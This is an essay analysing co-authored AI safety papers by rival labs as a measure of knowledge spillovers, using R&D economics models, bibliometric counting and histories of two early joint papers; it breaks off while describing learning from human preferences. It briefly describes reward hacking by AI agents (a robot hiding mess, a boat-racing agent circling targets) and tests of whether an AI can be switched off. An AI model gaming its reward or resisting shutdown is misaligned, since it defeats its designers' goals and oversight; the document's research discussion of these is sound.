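# Joint AI safety papers by rival labs as a measure of knowledge spillovers

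## Knowledge spillovers and what a joint paper can show

A knowledge spillover occurs when one organisation uses knowledge that another produced, without paying the full cost of producing it. Economists have studied spillovers, mostly among manufacturers, since at least the late 1950s because they affect how much firms spend on research and whether rivals gain by working together.

The same issue now arises in artificial intelligence (AI). A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies compete for customers and staff, and they keep many details of how they build their models secret. Yet since 2016 researchers at rival AI companies have co-authored papers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. A cross-lab paper, meaning one whose authors list at least two competing frontier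 labs as employers, may be evidence that safety knowledge passes between companies, or it may be a public statement that required little of its signatories. To tell which, one has to know how knowledge travels between rivals, when rivals have reason to let it travel, and what a company needs in order to use it.

### How knowledge moves between rivals

Knowledge leaves a company by several routes. Published papers and code are open to everyone, including competitors who paid nothing for them. Partners in joint work share knowledge with each other, including failed attempts and working habits that are rarely published. Researchers who change employers take their skills with them. People also share knowledge informally, at conferences or with former colleagues, which leaves almost no record. A company can also study a rival's product and copy what it finds. For example, an AI company can ask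 a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers.

A cross-lab paper is an imprecise record of joint work. Its author list shows that people from two companies had some contact, but not how much either side learned. Once the paper is published, other labs can read it as easily as the labs that wrote it, so the only advantage the participating labs keep is whatever they learned that the paper leaves out.

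*Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) counts knowledge as a spillover only while it is still valuable. A rival gains little from a company's findings if they get out after the company has already used its lead in the market. On that definition, a lab that publishes a safety method as soon as it works gives away more than a lab that publishes the same method two years later.

### A model of rivals that cooperate on research

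Much of the later economic work on research cooperation builds on a model by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers the cost of making a unit of the product:

c_i = A − x_i − βx_j

Here c_i is firm i's cost per unit, and A is the cost per unit without any research. The terms x_i and x_j are the research done by firm i and its rival, firm j, measured by how much it lowers each firm's own unit cost. The spillover rate, β, is the share of one firm's research that benefits the other, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

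In the model, research costs each firm γx_i²/2, so each improvement costs more than the last, and a larger γ makes all research more expensive. Buyers pay a price of a − bQ, where Q is the two firms' combined output, a is the price at which sales would fall to zero, and b is how much the price drops with each extra unit of output.

Suppose a = 100, b = 1, A = 50 and γ = 2, with a high spillover rate of 0.8. If the firms set their research budgets separately, each chooses a research level of about 8.8, and its unit cost is 50 − 8.8 − 0.8 × 8.8, or about 34.2. If they choose their research levels together to maximise combined profit, but still compete for sales, each chooses 15.6 and unit cost falls to 21.9. Profit per firm rises from about 404 to 434, and the price drops from about 56 to 48, so buyers gain as well. With a spillover rate of 0.2, joint budgeting reduces research instead.

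| Spillover rate β | Research per firm, separate budgets | Research per firm, joint budgets | Unit cost, separate | Unit cost, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.2 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.0 | 7.1 | 20.0 | 35.7 | 10.0 |

The switch comes at β = 1/2 because one firm's research helps the other above that value and harms it below. An extra unit of research by firm i lowers firm j's cost by β, which helps firm j, but it also lowers firm i's own cost by 1, which takes sales from firm j. In this model a firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect on firm j is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above 1/2, a firm that budgets alone ignores the benefit to its rival and does less research than would be best for the pair, so joint budgeting raises research. When β is below 1/2,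 firms that budget together do less research because they take into account the harm to each other.

In their erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) list three influences on the spillover rate, β. Pre-competitive research, which comes before the development of competing products, spills over more than applied development does. Standardised products lead to more spillover than differentiated ones. Members of a research agreement also learn more from each other than outsiders learn from them, although β reaches 1 only if communication is perfect and the partners make full use of what they hear, for example in a merged laboratory. Much safety research is pre-competitive, since a test for dangerous behaviour can often be run on any company's model. The spillover rate for such work may therefore be high before the labs sign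 any agreement, and a joint paper may be a result of spillovers that already existed.

In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang published an influential variant that treats sharing results and setting budgets jointly as separate choices. Partners in a research joint venture share everything they find, so β becomes 1, but they may or may not decide together how much to spend. According to Yang's summary in *Research Joint Ventures and Cartels in International Product R&D*, they found that technology improves least when partners share everything and budget separately, and most when they share everything and budget jointly. Separate budgets lead to free riding, because a firm that will receive all of its rival's results anyway has less reason to pay for its own, which also go straight to a competitor. The last row of the table illustrates this, although the 1992 model treats spillovers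 somewhat differently. With β at 1, research per firm is 7.1 under separate budgets and 20 under joint ones.

The top of that ranking has held up better than the bottom. In Yang's own model, where research raises a product's quality instead of lowering its cost, full sharing with joint budgets again gives the best quality, but the worst arrangement depends on the spillover rate. In *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, Kamien and Zang (1993) restate the earlier result in market terms, saying that sharing and joint budgeting together bring lower prices and higher profits than either does alone.

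Frontier labs that write a paper together at most pool some effort on one project. They still set their research budgets separately, which puts them close to the arrangement with the weakest incentives to share. *Disclosure Policy, and Competition and Cartelization in R&D* (2004) models firms that make interchangeable products and choose how much to disclose. In the model, firms that compete in research disclose nothing, while firms that set their research spending together disclose everything. If this result carries over, rival labs with separate budgets should withhold whatever is commercially useful, and their joint papers should contain mainly knowledge that gives no lab a competitive advantage.

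D'Aspremont and Jacquemin's result may not carry over fully. They called their own analysis very partial, and it covers only two firms, one product and a fixed spillover rate. Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, extended the comparison to larger groups of firms and found that, when spillovers are large enough, research fails to meet even a second-best standard of social efficiency, with or without cooperation. Cooperation between labs therefore does not show that they do enough research between them.

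### What a company needs before it can use a rival's knowledge

The basic model assumes that a firm receives the share β of a rival's research without effort. Cohen and Levinthal objected that outside knowledge is of little use to a firm that cannot understand it. They used the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it. A firm builds this ability mainly by doing related research of its own, so research produces both new findings and a better grasp of other people's findings.

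Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, showed that spillovers can encourage research, contrary to the usual view that they discourage it, because a firm has to do its own research to benefit from its rivals' knowledge. Their data covered 1,719 business units of 318 American firms in the mid-1970s. Research spending rose with spillovers in two of the four broad industries they could examine separately, chemicals and electrical equipment, although the result fell just short of statistical significance under one of their estimation methods.

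In their 1990 article, Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. A gatekeeper's own understanding is not enough, because the colleagues need background knowledge too. A single safety researcher who co-signs a paper with a rival's staff is in much the same position. What that researcher learned may not spread if nobody on the teams that train and release models can use it. Cohen and Levinthal also held that absorption is harder when a field moves fast and its knowledge is not written down, and both conditions fit AI. They advised firms in cooperative ventures that taking part covers only a portion of the cost, and that each partner must also invest internally.

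Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, built this cost into the model and derived an effective spillover rate that is typically lower than β. In one version, difficulty of absorption runs from 0 (effortless) to 1 (impossible). For two equal firms with complete sharing (β = 1) and a difficulty of 0.5, an extra unit of the rival's research lowers a firm's cost by only 0.25. An extra unit of the firm's own research lowers its cost by 1 directly and by another 0.25 because the firm now understands more of the rival's work, for a total of 1.25. The effective rate is the ratio of the two, 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, which is well below the 1/2 at which joint budgeting starts to raise research. Leahy and Neary concluded that the case for encouraging joint ventures is weaker than economists had thought, even when the members share all their information.

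Frontier labs are probably the organisations best able to absorb each other's safety research, since they train similar models and hire from the same small pool of people. But a lab with a small safety team may learn much less from a joint paper than a lab with a large one.

### Why safety knowledge may differ from product knowledge

The models above concern knowledge that makes a product cheaper or better. Sharing that knowledge helps the rival take sales from the sender. A method that only makes a model safer, without improving its price or performance, removes most of that risk. Labs also have a reason to share such methods. A serious accident at one lab could bring new regulation or a loss of public trust for every lab, and with very capable systems the damage might extend beyond one company's customers. Each lab therefore gains when a rival learns to avoid accidents, even if the rival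 pays nothing for the method.

Some safety methods also improve products, which gives labs a reason not to share them and makes joint papers harder to explain. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably reduces harmful behaviour, but it also makes the model easier to sell. A team that tests for dangerous abilities has to know how to get the best performance out of a model, which is also commercially useful. Outsiders often cannot tell which safety methods have commercial value. Other safety measures slow a company down. A lab may be glad to see its rivals adopt such measures while it hesitates to adopt them itself, and its researchers could sign a paper recommending them whether or not the lab follows them.

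### Cheap and costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows commitment because an uncommitted party would find it too expensive to imitate. For example, a used-car seller can offer a two-year warranty, which costs little if the car is sound and a great deal if it is not. Just saying that the car runs well is a cheap signal, since dishonest sellers can say it as easily as honest ones.

Joint papers differ in how much they require from the labs involved. A position paper argues for a view or an agenda and reports no new experiment. Signing one takes some reading, some comments on a draft and perhaps an employer's permission. A researcher can do all of that even if their company plans to change nothing. An experimental paper reports new results, and producing them takes staff time and computing power. A lab contributes more still if it gives a competitor's researchers access to an unreleased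 model or publishes a method that rivals can use. Authors list their employers, but a signature may commit only the person who signed.

An expensive joint paper is better evidence that the labs were serious about collaborating than that they learned from it. Two labs can spend heavily on a joint experiment that teaches neither of them much, and one lab can pass on an idea worth months of work in a ten-minute conversation.

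### Four questions for each case

Since a paper's existence settles so little, each case needs the same four questions.

1. Who signed? One name from each lab on a list of forty academics suggests much less contact than two teams that worked together for a year. It also matters whether the signatories build and test models or mainly write about policy.
2. What work did the labs share? They may have shared only a text, or also data, code, experiments and access to models. The further down that list they went, the more chances they had to learn something they could not have read elsewhere.
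3. What changed inside the labs afterwards? A spillover requires use. The best evidence is a test, a training method or a company rule that a lab adopted after the paper and that resembles what a rival had developed. Citations are weaker evidence, because a researcher can cite a method that the company never uses.
4. What else could explain the change? New laws, public pressure, a recent hire or the same idea occurring to two teams could each produce the same result. If a lab that did not sign made the same change at the same time, the joint paper was probably not the cause.

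Rivals may work together for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge. The economist Sovinsky studied American research joint ventures around a change in antitrust policy. After the change, makers of computers and semiconductors were on average 41% less likely to join a venture, telecommunications companies 34%, and oil refiners 33%. She read the drop as consistent with rivals using joint ventures to collude. Her evidence concerns formal ventures in other industries, and it does not show that AI safety papers serve the same purpose. For a joint paper, milder motives are more likely than collusion, such as a wish to influence regulators, to look responsible, or to support an agenda that its authors personally believe in.

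A joint paper is not proof of a spillover, because the labs may have merely written down what all of them already knew. Spillovers can also happen without a joint paper, as when a lab reads a competitor's publication, rebuilds the method and applies it to its own models.

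## How joint papers are counted

Joint papers are the easiest sign of contact between rival labs to count, though they do not prove a spillover. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has several ways of counting them. Depending on the method, the same three papers can show contact between labs rising fiftyfold, staying about level or falling.

### From a byline to a number

Every method starts from the byline, the list of authors and employers at the top of a paper. Publication databases miss many AI conference papers and often leave out employers, so *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) extracted affiliations directly from the files of 20,549 papers. The files contained 25,581 different strings naming institutions, many of them different versions of the same institution's name, and classifying the doubtful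 ones by hand took about 35 hours.

Yamauchi and Katsurai treated a paper as joint if at least one author worked for a company and at least one for an academic institution. About 9% of the papers (1,919) qualified. They used whole counting, in which each joint paper counts as one regardless of how many authors come from each side. Applied to rival labs, this method would count a paper written by two people, one from each lab, the same as a paper by one person from each lab and forty academics.

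Fractional counting divides the credit for a paper. *Constructing bibliometric networks* (Perianes-Rodriguez, Waltman and van Eck, 2016) gives an example in which each of three co-authors receives a third of a paper, whereas whole counting gives each of them a full one. If credit is divided among authors, a lab's credit is its share of the authors. Fractional counting can also divide credit equally among institutions, so that a lab with ten authors gets the same credit as a university with one.

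Pair counting measures links between co-authors. A paper with n authors contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A cross-lab pair is two co-authors who work for different frontier labs. For a paper by two labs, the number of cross-lab pairs is the number of authors from one lab multiplied by the number from the other. For three labs, it is the sum of these products for each combination of two labs.

### Three bylines

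*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) proposed research problems about accidents in machine learning. Of its six authors, three worked at Google Brain, which became part of Google DeepMind in 2023, and one each at OpenAI, Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley. Six authors make 15 pairs, and three of these link Google with OpenAI, because each Google author pairs with the one OpenAI author.

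*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argues for testing models for dangerous abilities. It has 21 authors: ten from Google DeepMind, two from OpenAI, one from Anthropic and eight from universities and research organisations. Of the 210 possible pairs of authors, 32 (10 × 2 + 10 × 1 + 2 × 1) link two of the three labs.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommended monitoring the reasoning that models write out. Of its 41 authors, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. That makes 66 + 55 + 30 = 151 cross-lab pairs, out of 820 pairs among all the authors. Meta and Amazon had one author each, and counting them as frontier labs too would raise the number of cross-lab pairs by 30%, to 196.

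### Correcting for long bylines

Pair counts grow faster than the number of authors. If every team on a paper doubles in size, the number of pairs between teams quadruples, although no author has any more time to talk to the others. Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* gives the extreme case of a physics paper with 1,000 authors. Such a paper contains 499,500 pairs, and its authors are unlikely to all know each other.

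Newman gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), as if each author divided their time equally among the n − 1 others. He then added up each pair's weights across all their joint papers. For example, if two scientists share three papers with four, two and three authors, their tie has a weight of 1/3 + 1 + 1/2, or 11/6. Newman called this method a rough approximation, since people spend more time with some co-authors than with others.

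Before he added weights, the physicists with the shortest average distance to everyone else in the network were always experimentalists, who work in large groups. They no longer dominated after the correction. In high-energy theory, a physicist with only three listed collaborators ranked fifth among about 8,000 authors, because those ties were strong and the collaborators were well connected.

Perianes-Rodriguez and colleagues recommended Newman's weight for many purposes. They compared a researcher who writes a paper with five others to one who writes a paper with 500 others. If every link counts as one, the second researcher's decision to collaborate counts 100 times as much as the first's. With Newman's weight, both decisions count equally.

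Papers with many authors still have an advantage under this scheme, because a paper with 41 authors involves 41 such decisions. *Full and Fractional Counting in Bibliometric Networks* (Leydesdorff and Park, 2016), a reply to that article, noted that the article's small worked example gave three papers a total weight of seven. One of the alternatives it proposed is to divide by the number of pairs, so that each pair on a paper with n authors has a weight of 2/(n(n − 1)) and the paper's pairs add up to one.

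The table applies these methods to the three bylines. It also includes a weight of 1/√(n − 1), a milder correction used in a network study of safety papers (discussed below).

| Method | 2016 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting: cross-lab papers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Fractional counting by author: the labs' credit | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| Fractional counting by institution: the labs' credit | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
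| Cross-lab pairs, unweighted | 3 | 32 | 151 | 50 |
| Cross-lab pairs, weight 1/√(n − 1) | 1.34 | 7.16 | 23.9 | 18 |
| Cross-lab pairs, weight 1/(n − 1) | 0.60 | 1.60 | 3.78 | 6.3 |
| Cross-lab pairs, weight 2/(n(n − 1)) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Three papers are too few to establish a trend, and a different choice of papers could reverse the direction of any row. They do show how much of an apparent trend can come from the counting method. The labs supplied more authors each time (4, then 13, then 22), but the number from other organisations grew faster, so the labs' share of the credit fell. The number of cross-lab pairs rose steeply because it depends on the product of the team sizes.

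Even the sixfold rise under Newman's weight comes mainly from the larger number of lab employees who signed the papers. If authors divide their time equally, as Newman assumes, the share of co-authoring time that the average lab author spent with people from rival labs changed little, from 30% in 2016 to 25% in 2023 and 34% in 2025.

Another part of the rise reflects which companies existed at the time. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so the 2016 paper could not have had authors from there. The number of Google-OpenAI pairs rose from 3 to 20 to 66, but their share of all pairs fell from 20% to 10% to 8%.

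Newman added up weights across papers because people who write together repeatedly probably know each other better. Of the 186 cross-lab pairs, only two appear together on a second paper. Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI signed the 2023 paper with Allan Dafoe and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind. All three signed another in 2025, but by then Kokotajlo had moved to another organisation. So no two people on these three papers wrote together more than once while working for rival labs.

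The unweighted pair count is the easiest measure of spillovers to misread. It is an upper limit on the number of contacts between labs, and on a paper with 41 authors most of those contacts may never have happened. Weighting each pair by 2/(n(n − 1)) is more informative about a single paper, because it gives the share of possible collaborations that were between rivals. It doesn't measure how much work went into the paper, so a short statement and a year of joint experiments get the same score if their bylines match.

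### A network of 200 safety papers

Two doctoral students in social science at Columbia University applied pair counting to the whole field. They built a co-authorship network from 200 AI safety papers published between 2015 and 2025 and asked researchers in the field to check the data. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

The students chose the papers by hand to capture what people in the field regard as its canon. They started from landmark papers, followed social media and online forums, and searched for work by prominent researchers. They then compared their list with four reading lists compiled by experts, including a Harvard course syllabus and the references in a safety textbook.

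In the network of individuals, they gave each pair of co-authors on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/√(n − 1) and called this Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula has no square root. On a ten-author paper, his weight for each pair is 1/9, while theirs is 1/3. Under Newman's formula, every author gets a total weight of 1 from each joint paper. With the square root, an author of a 41-author paper gets 6.3 times as much as an author of a two-author paper, so long author lists keep much of the influence that Newman wanted to remove.

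The students used a different formula for the network of institutions. If a paper has *a* authors from one institution and *b* from another, the link between them has weight ln(1 + *ab*), where ln is the natural logarithm. A paper with five authors from each side gets ln 26, or 3.3, and a paper with nine from one side and one from the other gets ln 10, or 2.3. The idea is that more points of contact mean a stronger collaboration, although each additional contact adds less than the one before.

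This formula ignores how many other authors a paper has. The link between Google and OpenAI has a weight of 1.4 on the 2016 paper, 3.0 on the 2023 paper and 4.2 on the 2025 paper. If one researcher from each company wrote a paper with no other co-authors, the link would have a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7, which is a sixth of the 2025 figure. Those two researchers would almost certainly have learned more from each other than most pairs of co-authors on a 41-author paper.

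Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions with the most papers among the 200, but they ranked far below elite universities in eigenvector centrality, which is high for institutions with strong links to other high-scoring institutions. The students concluded that the labs are surprisingly insular. A lab can rank first in output and much lower in centrality because papers written entirely in-house add to its output without creating links. The mistake about Newman's formula does not affect this finding, because the network of institutions does not use the formula.

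The result fits the economic models' prediction that rivals with separate budgets will share little. But it is weak evidence, because centrality depends on links to every kind of institution, not just to other labs. A lab that worked often with one rival and never with a university could still score low. Knowledge can also spill over without joint papers, since rivals can read whatever a lab publishes on its own.

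Fewer than 10% of authors in the network listed different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the top quarter by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of those with multiple affiliations had changed employers mid-career. When someone publishes one paper at a university and a later one at a company, the network links the two groups even if they never worked together.

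This pattern may partly reflect how many papers each author has written. An author with a single paper in the collection cannot have different affiliations on different papers and is unlikely to connect otherwise separate groups, while prolific authors have more chances to do both. A fairer test would compare authors with one employer to authors with several employers and the same number of papers.

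Readers of the study mostly objected to the choice of papers. One thought 200 was far too few, since a single fellowship programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. That reader estimated that the publication lists of MATS and similar programmes would yield 400 to 500 safety papers, many of them missing from the collection. These programmes borrow mentors from universities and companies, which could make universities look more central than they are. Another reader wanted the students to state their selection rule because it shapes the conclusions, and noted that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* alone has about 5,000 citations.

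The students agreed that a larger and less selective collection of papers would be a useful check, and said they planned to make one. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared distorting the picture of a fragmented field. They also accepted that the universities might seem prominent only because fellows may list their graduate programmes even when they did the work alongside people in industry. If that happened often, the labs are less insular than they appear in the network.

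The study also does not compare AI safety with another field, though the students have considered adding one, possibly AI capabilities research. Without that comparison, the labs' low rank could reflect how companies publish in general and have little to do with safety.

### Why researchers count co-authors instead of citations

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a larger 2026 study by Roytburg and Miller, used the keyword approach that the Columbia students had avoided. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge whether each match was relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

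Roytburg and Miller asked whether people who work on AI safety collaborate with people who work on AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as bias. They found that the two groups mostly work separately, with 83.1% of co-author links joining people in the same category. Only 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of links within a category rose to 90.7%. As in the smaller study, the connections between communities depended heavily on a few people.

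Unlike the Columbia students, Roytburg and Miller left authors with a single paper out of the author network, which reduced it to 4,564 people. Otherwise the results would have partly reflected how many such authors each community had. They also excluded preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before or without peer review. They did so because preprints lack review, because a paper might be counted twice, and because relevant preprints are difficult to find without following the links they meant to measure. Excluding preprints would weaken a study of rival labs, since all three of the joint papers above appeared as preprints, and a collection limited to conference proceedings misses any joint statement that never goes to a conference.

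Both research teams preferred co-authorship to citations. Roytburg and Miller considered co-authorship the most direct evidence that people collaborated and engaged with each other's research. They saw citations as a noisy and imperfect sign of how readers received an idea, further complicated by having a direction. The Columbia students similarly said that a citation can be approving or critical, and that they knew of no convincing way to adjust for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field. They also said they were studying the structure of collaboration, not influence.

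A knowledge spillover runs from one organisation to another. If an OpenAI paper cites a method from Google DeepMind, the citation shows who had the idea first and who at least knew about it later. A co-author link has no direction, so it cannot show which lab learned from which. Co-authorship is the better measure of who worked together, while citations come closer to measuring whose knowledge went where, although they do not prove that a company used it.

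### What a byline leaves out

All of these methods treat the byline as a record of who collaborated. Katz and Martin (1997), in *What is Research Collaboration?*, concluded that co-authorship is only a partial indicator of collaboration. They also showed that two institutions can appear to have collaborated when no two individuals did. This can happen when one person has two employers. On the 2023 paper, for example, one author listed both the University of Oxford and the Collective Intelligence Project, which is enough to link them in a network of institutions.

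Much collaboration does not lead to co-authorship. Laudel (2002), in *What do we measure by co-authorships?*, interviewed scientists about what each collaborator had contributed and received in return, and compared the answers with lists of authors and acknowledgements. About half of the collaborations were not mentioned in publications, and about a third led only to an acknowledgement. If those two groups do not overlap, about one collaboration in six led to co-authorship.

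Amodei and colleagues, for example, use a footnote to thank Greg Wayne, who is not an author, for suggesting an idea in the paper. A count of authors misses this contribution, although a good suggestion may matter more than the work of several listed authors. Laudel's proportions may not hold for rival companies, whose staff have to keep secrets. They may prefer not to acknowledge help from a competitor, which would make the hidden share larger. Secrecy may also prevent most informal help.

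Authorship also depends on the kind of work someone did. According to the textbook chapter *Measuring research output*, few people dispute that a substantial intellectual contribution deserves authorship, but they agree less about technical or routine work. Writing part of the text is not necessary for authorship, and not always sufficient. An engineer who sets up a rival's access to a model could therefore pass on much practical knowledge without becoming an author.

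The opposite problem is honorary authorship, in which someone signs a paper without contributing enough to earn authorship. This is hard to detect in large teams because outsiders cannot see who did what. The formal credit system in very large physics collaborations does not separate individual contributions, so employers have to find out through informal channels whom to hire or promote.

Counting cross-lab pairs magnifies the effect of each name. Korbak and colleagues listed four "expert endorsers" separately from the authors, one of them from Anthropic. Had that person been listed as an author, the number of cross-lab pairs would have risen by 17, from 151 to 168, without anyone doing more work. Nothing suggests that any author on the three papers was honorary, but a measure that changes this much with one name is a poor guide to how much two labs worked together.

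Statements of who did what would help, and some journals require them. The first pages of two of the three papers give a hint. The 2016 paper marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors, but both worked at Google, so they are not a cross-lab pair. The 2025 paper has two equal first authors, from the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and three equal senior authors, one from each of the three frontier labs. The senior authors form three cross-lab pairs, which are a better place to look for real contact between the labs than the other 148 cross-lab pairs.

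## Two early joint papers, 2016 and 2017

Two early joint papers have six authors each, few enough to examine individually. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (June 2016) set out a research agenda. A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reported an experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind. At the time, the labs competed mostly for researchers because they had few products.

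### Rivals with little to sell

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly in reaction to Google. Musk later sued OpenAI, and at the trial he traced the idea to conversations with Google's co-founder Larry Page (Michigan Public, 2026). He testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent for AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk had an interest in stressing OpenAI's original purpose, but emails from the time also show a rivalry. Altman warned Musk in a December 2015 email that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year (reproduced by thevergetoday.pages.dev, 2024).

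The 2016 paper links OpenAI with Google Brain, and the 2017 paper links OpenAI with DeepMind. DeepMind already belonged to Google but worked separately from Google Brain, the company's other main AI group.

In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff and relied on donations, according to Dario Amodei, one of its researchers (Wiblin 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). OpenAI had no sales to lose to a rival, so it risked less by sharing research than a company with competing products would. Cooperation under those conditions is weak evidence of how the same labs behave now.

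The labs also had friendly ties. DeepMind had co-founded the Partnership on AI, an industry body, and OpenAI joined it in early 2017, according to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's site (2017). Amodei told Wiblin that he had known some of DeepMind's founders for a while, and that friendships between the major organisations made conflict less likely. He encouraged listeners to apply to DeepMind's safety team as well as his own.

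### A shared list of problems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) has six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. The byline lists Paul Christiano under Berkeley, but according to the acknowledgements he did a minority of his work as a contractor and at OpenAI. He also wrote OpenAI's announcement of the paper with Greg Brockman, the lab's chief technology officer. Counting Christiano under OpenAI would double the number of Google-OpenAI author pairs from three to six.

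The project began with Amodei's experience of speech recognition. Systems that understood American speakers almost perfectly failed badly on other accents, without warning. He told Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, that research on such failures was scattered across unrelated literatures, and that he had wanted one paper to review it and propose next steps. He and Olah, who sat next to each other at Google Brain, started writing down open problems.

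Several of the authors already knew each other. The funder Open Philanthropy had interviewed Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt together when Amodei still worked at the Chinese company Baidu. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy wrote in June 2016 that four of the six authors were the funder's friends and technical advisers. The paper therefore grew out of these personal ties, and probably needed no agreement between Google and OpenAI beyond permission to publish.

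The authors defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They described five problems, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
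- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw out sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it can't ask the owner about every object.
- Safe exploration: the robot should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The first two problems come from giving the system the wrong goal. In the third, the designers can recognise the right behaviour but lack the resources to check it often enough. The last two can occur even with the right goal, while the system is learning or when its surroundings change.

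For each problem, the paper discusses possible solutions and their flaws. To prevent side effects, for example, designers could penalise the robot for any change to its surroundings, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That fails if the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing would mean dropping it.

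The authors also proposed experiments, such as building a speech recogniser that knows when it is unsure about noisy or accented speech, but they did not run any together. Their joint work was a literature review and a research agenda, which makes this a position paper. Earlier informal writing by two of them, including Christiano's blog, inspired parts of the paper, so some of its ideas came from outside the companies.

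Contact between the labs extended beyond the listed authors: Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave detailed feedback. At least one senior person at DeepMind therefore knew the agenda before the public did, although nobody from DeepMind was an author.

Signing the paper carried some risk to a researcher's reputation, because many in the field did not take AI safety seriously. In a later conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, one, apparently Olah, described the paper as "almost a kind of political project". The aim was to collect problems that people found reasonable and recruit credible authors from several institutions. He recalled talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He thought the problems in the paper were not quite the right ones, but that it had succeeded as a "consensus-building exercise".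 By that account, its main purpose was to change opinion in the field, which it could do without the labs learning anything from each other.

### What the labs did with the list

OpenAI has the clearest record of using the agenda. In OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), Christiano and Brockman wrote that developers were already building some of the problems into OpenAI Gym, the lab's toolkit for testing AI agents. That work began before the joint paper came out, so the finished paper cannot have caused it.

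Amodei moved to OpenAI in July 2016, a month after the 2016 paper came out, and continued the work there. In one experiment, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned that it could score more by circling a lagoon full of targets than by finishing the race, a simple example of reward hacking. Amodei presented the 2017 experiment to Wiblin as progress on reward hacking and scalable oversight. OpenAI clearly used the paper's research agenda, but it had also hired the lead author, and his move explains the follow-up work better than Schulman's co-authorship does.

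DeepMind's safety research also overlapped with the 2016 list. In December, Fortune (2017) described DeepMind tests of whether people could turn off an AI that became dangerous, whether it caused side effects and whether it adapted to conditions unlike those in training. Side effects and changed conditions are both on the list. DeepMind's researchers recommended the 2016 paper as background reading when they announced the 2017 experiment.

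DeepMind's researchers had other sources as well. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had written about limiting an AI's impact in 2012, and Amodei and colleagues cited him. By June 2016 he had also written a paper with DeepMind's Laurent Orseau on how to interrupt AI agents safely. DeepMind could therefore have arrived at similar tests without the paper by Amodei and colleagues. If that paper did influence DeepMind, knowledge spread to a lab that had not co-written it.

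The evidence from Google Brain is thinnest. Olah (2016) was eager for more work across institutions in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and the authors thanked the Google Brain team for encouraging them to publish. Neither is evidence that Google changed a product or a training method.

### Teaching a goal through comparisons

The 2017 experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward, but for many other tasks it is hard to write a formula for success. OpenAI's staff spent two hours writing one for a simulated robot's backflip, and thought the resulting flip much less elegant than the one the robot learned from human judgements.

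The method replaces the formula with a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour people prefer. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in a game or simulation. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the model predicts.
2. The system picks two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person chooses the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
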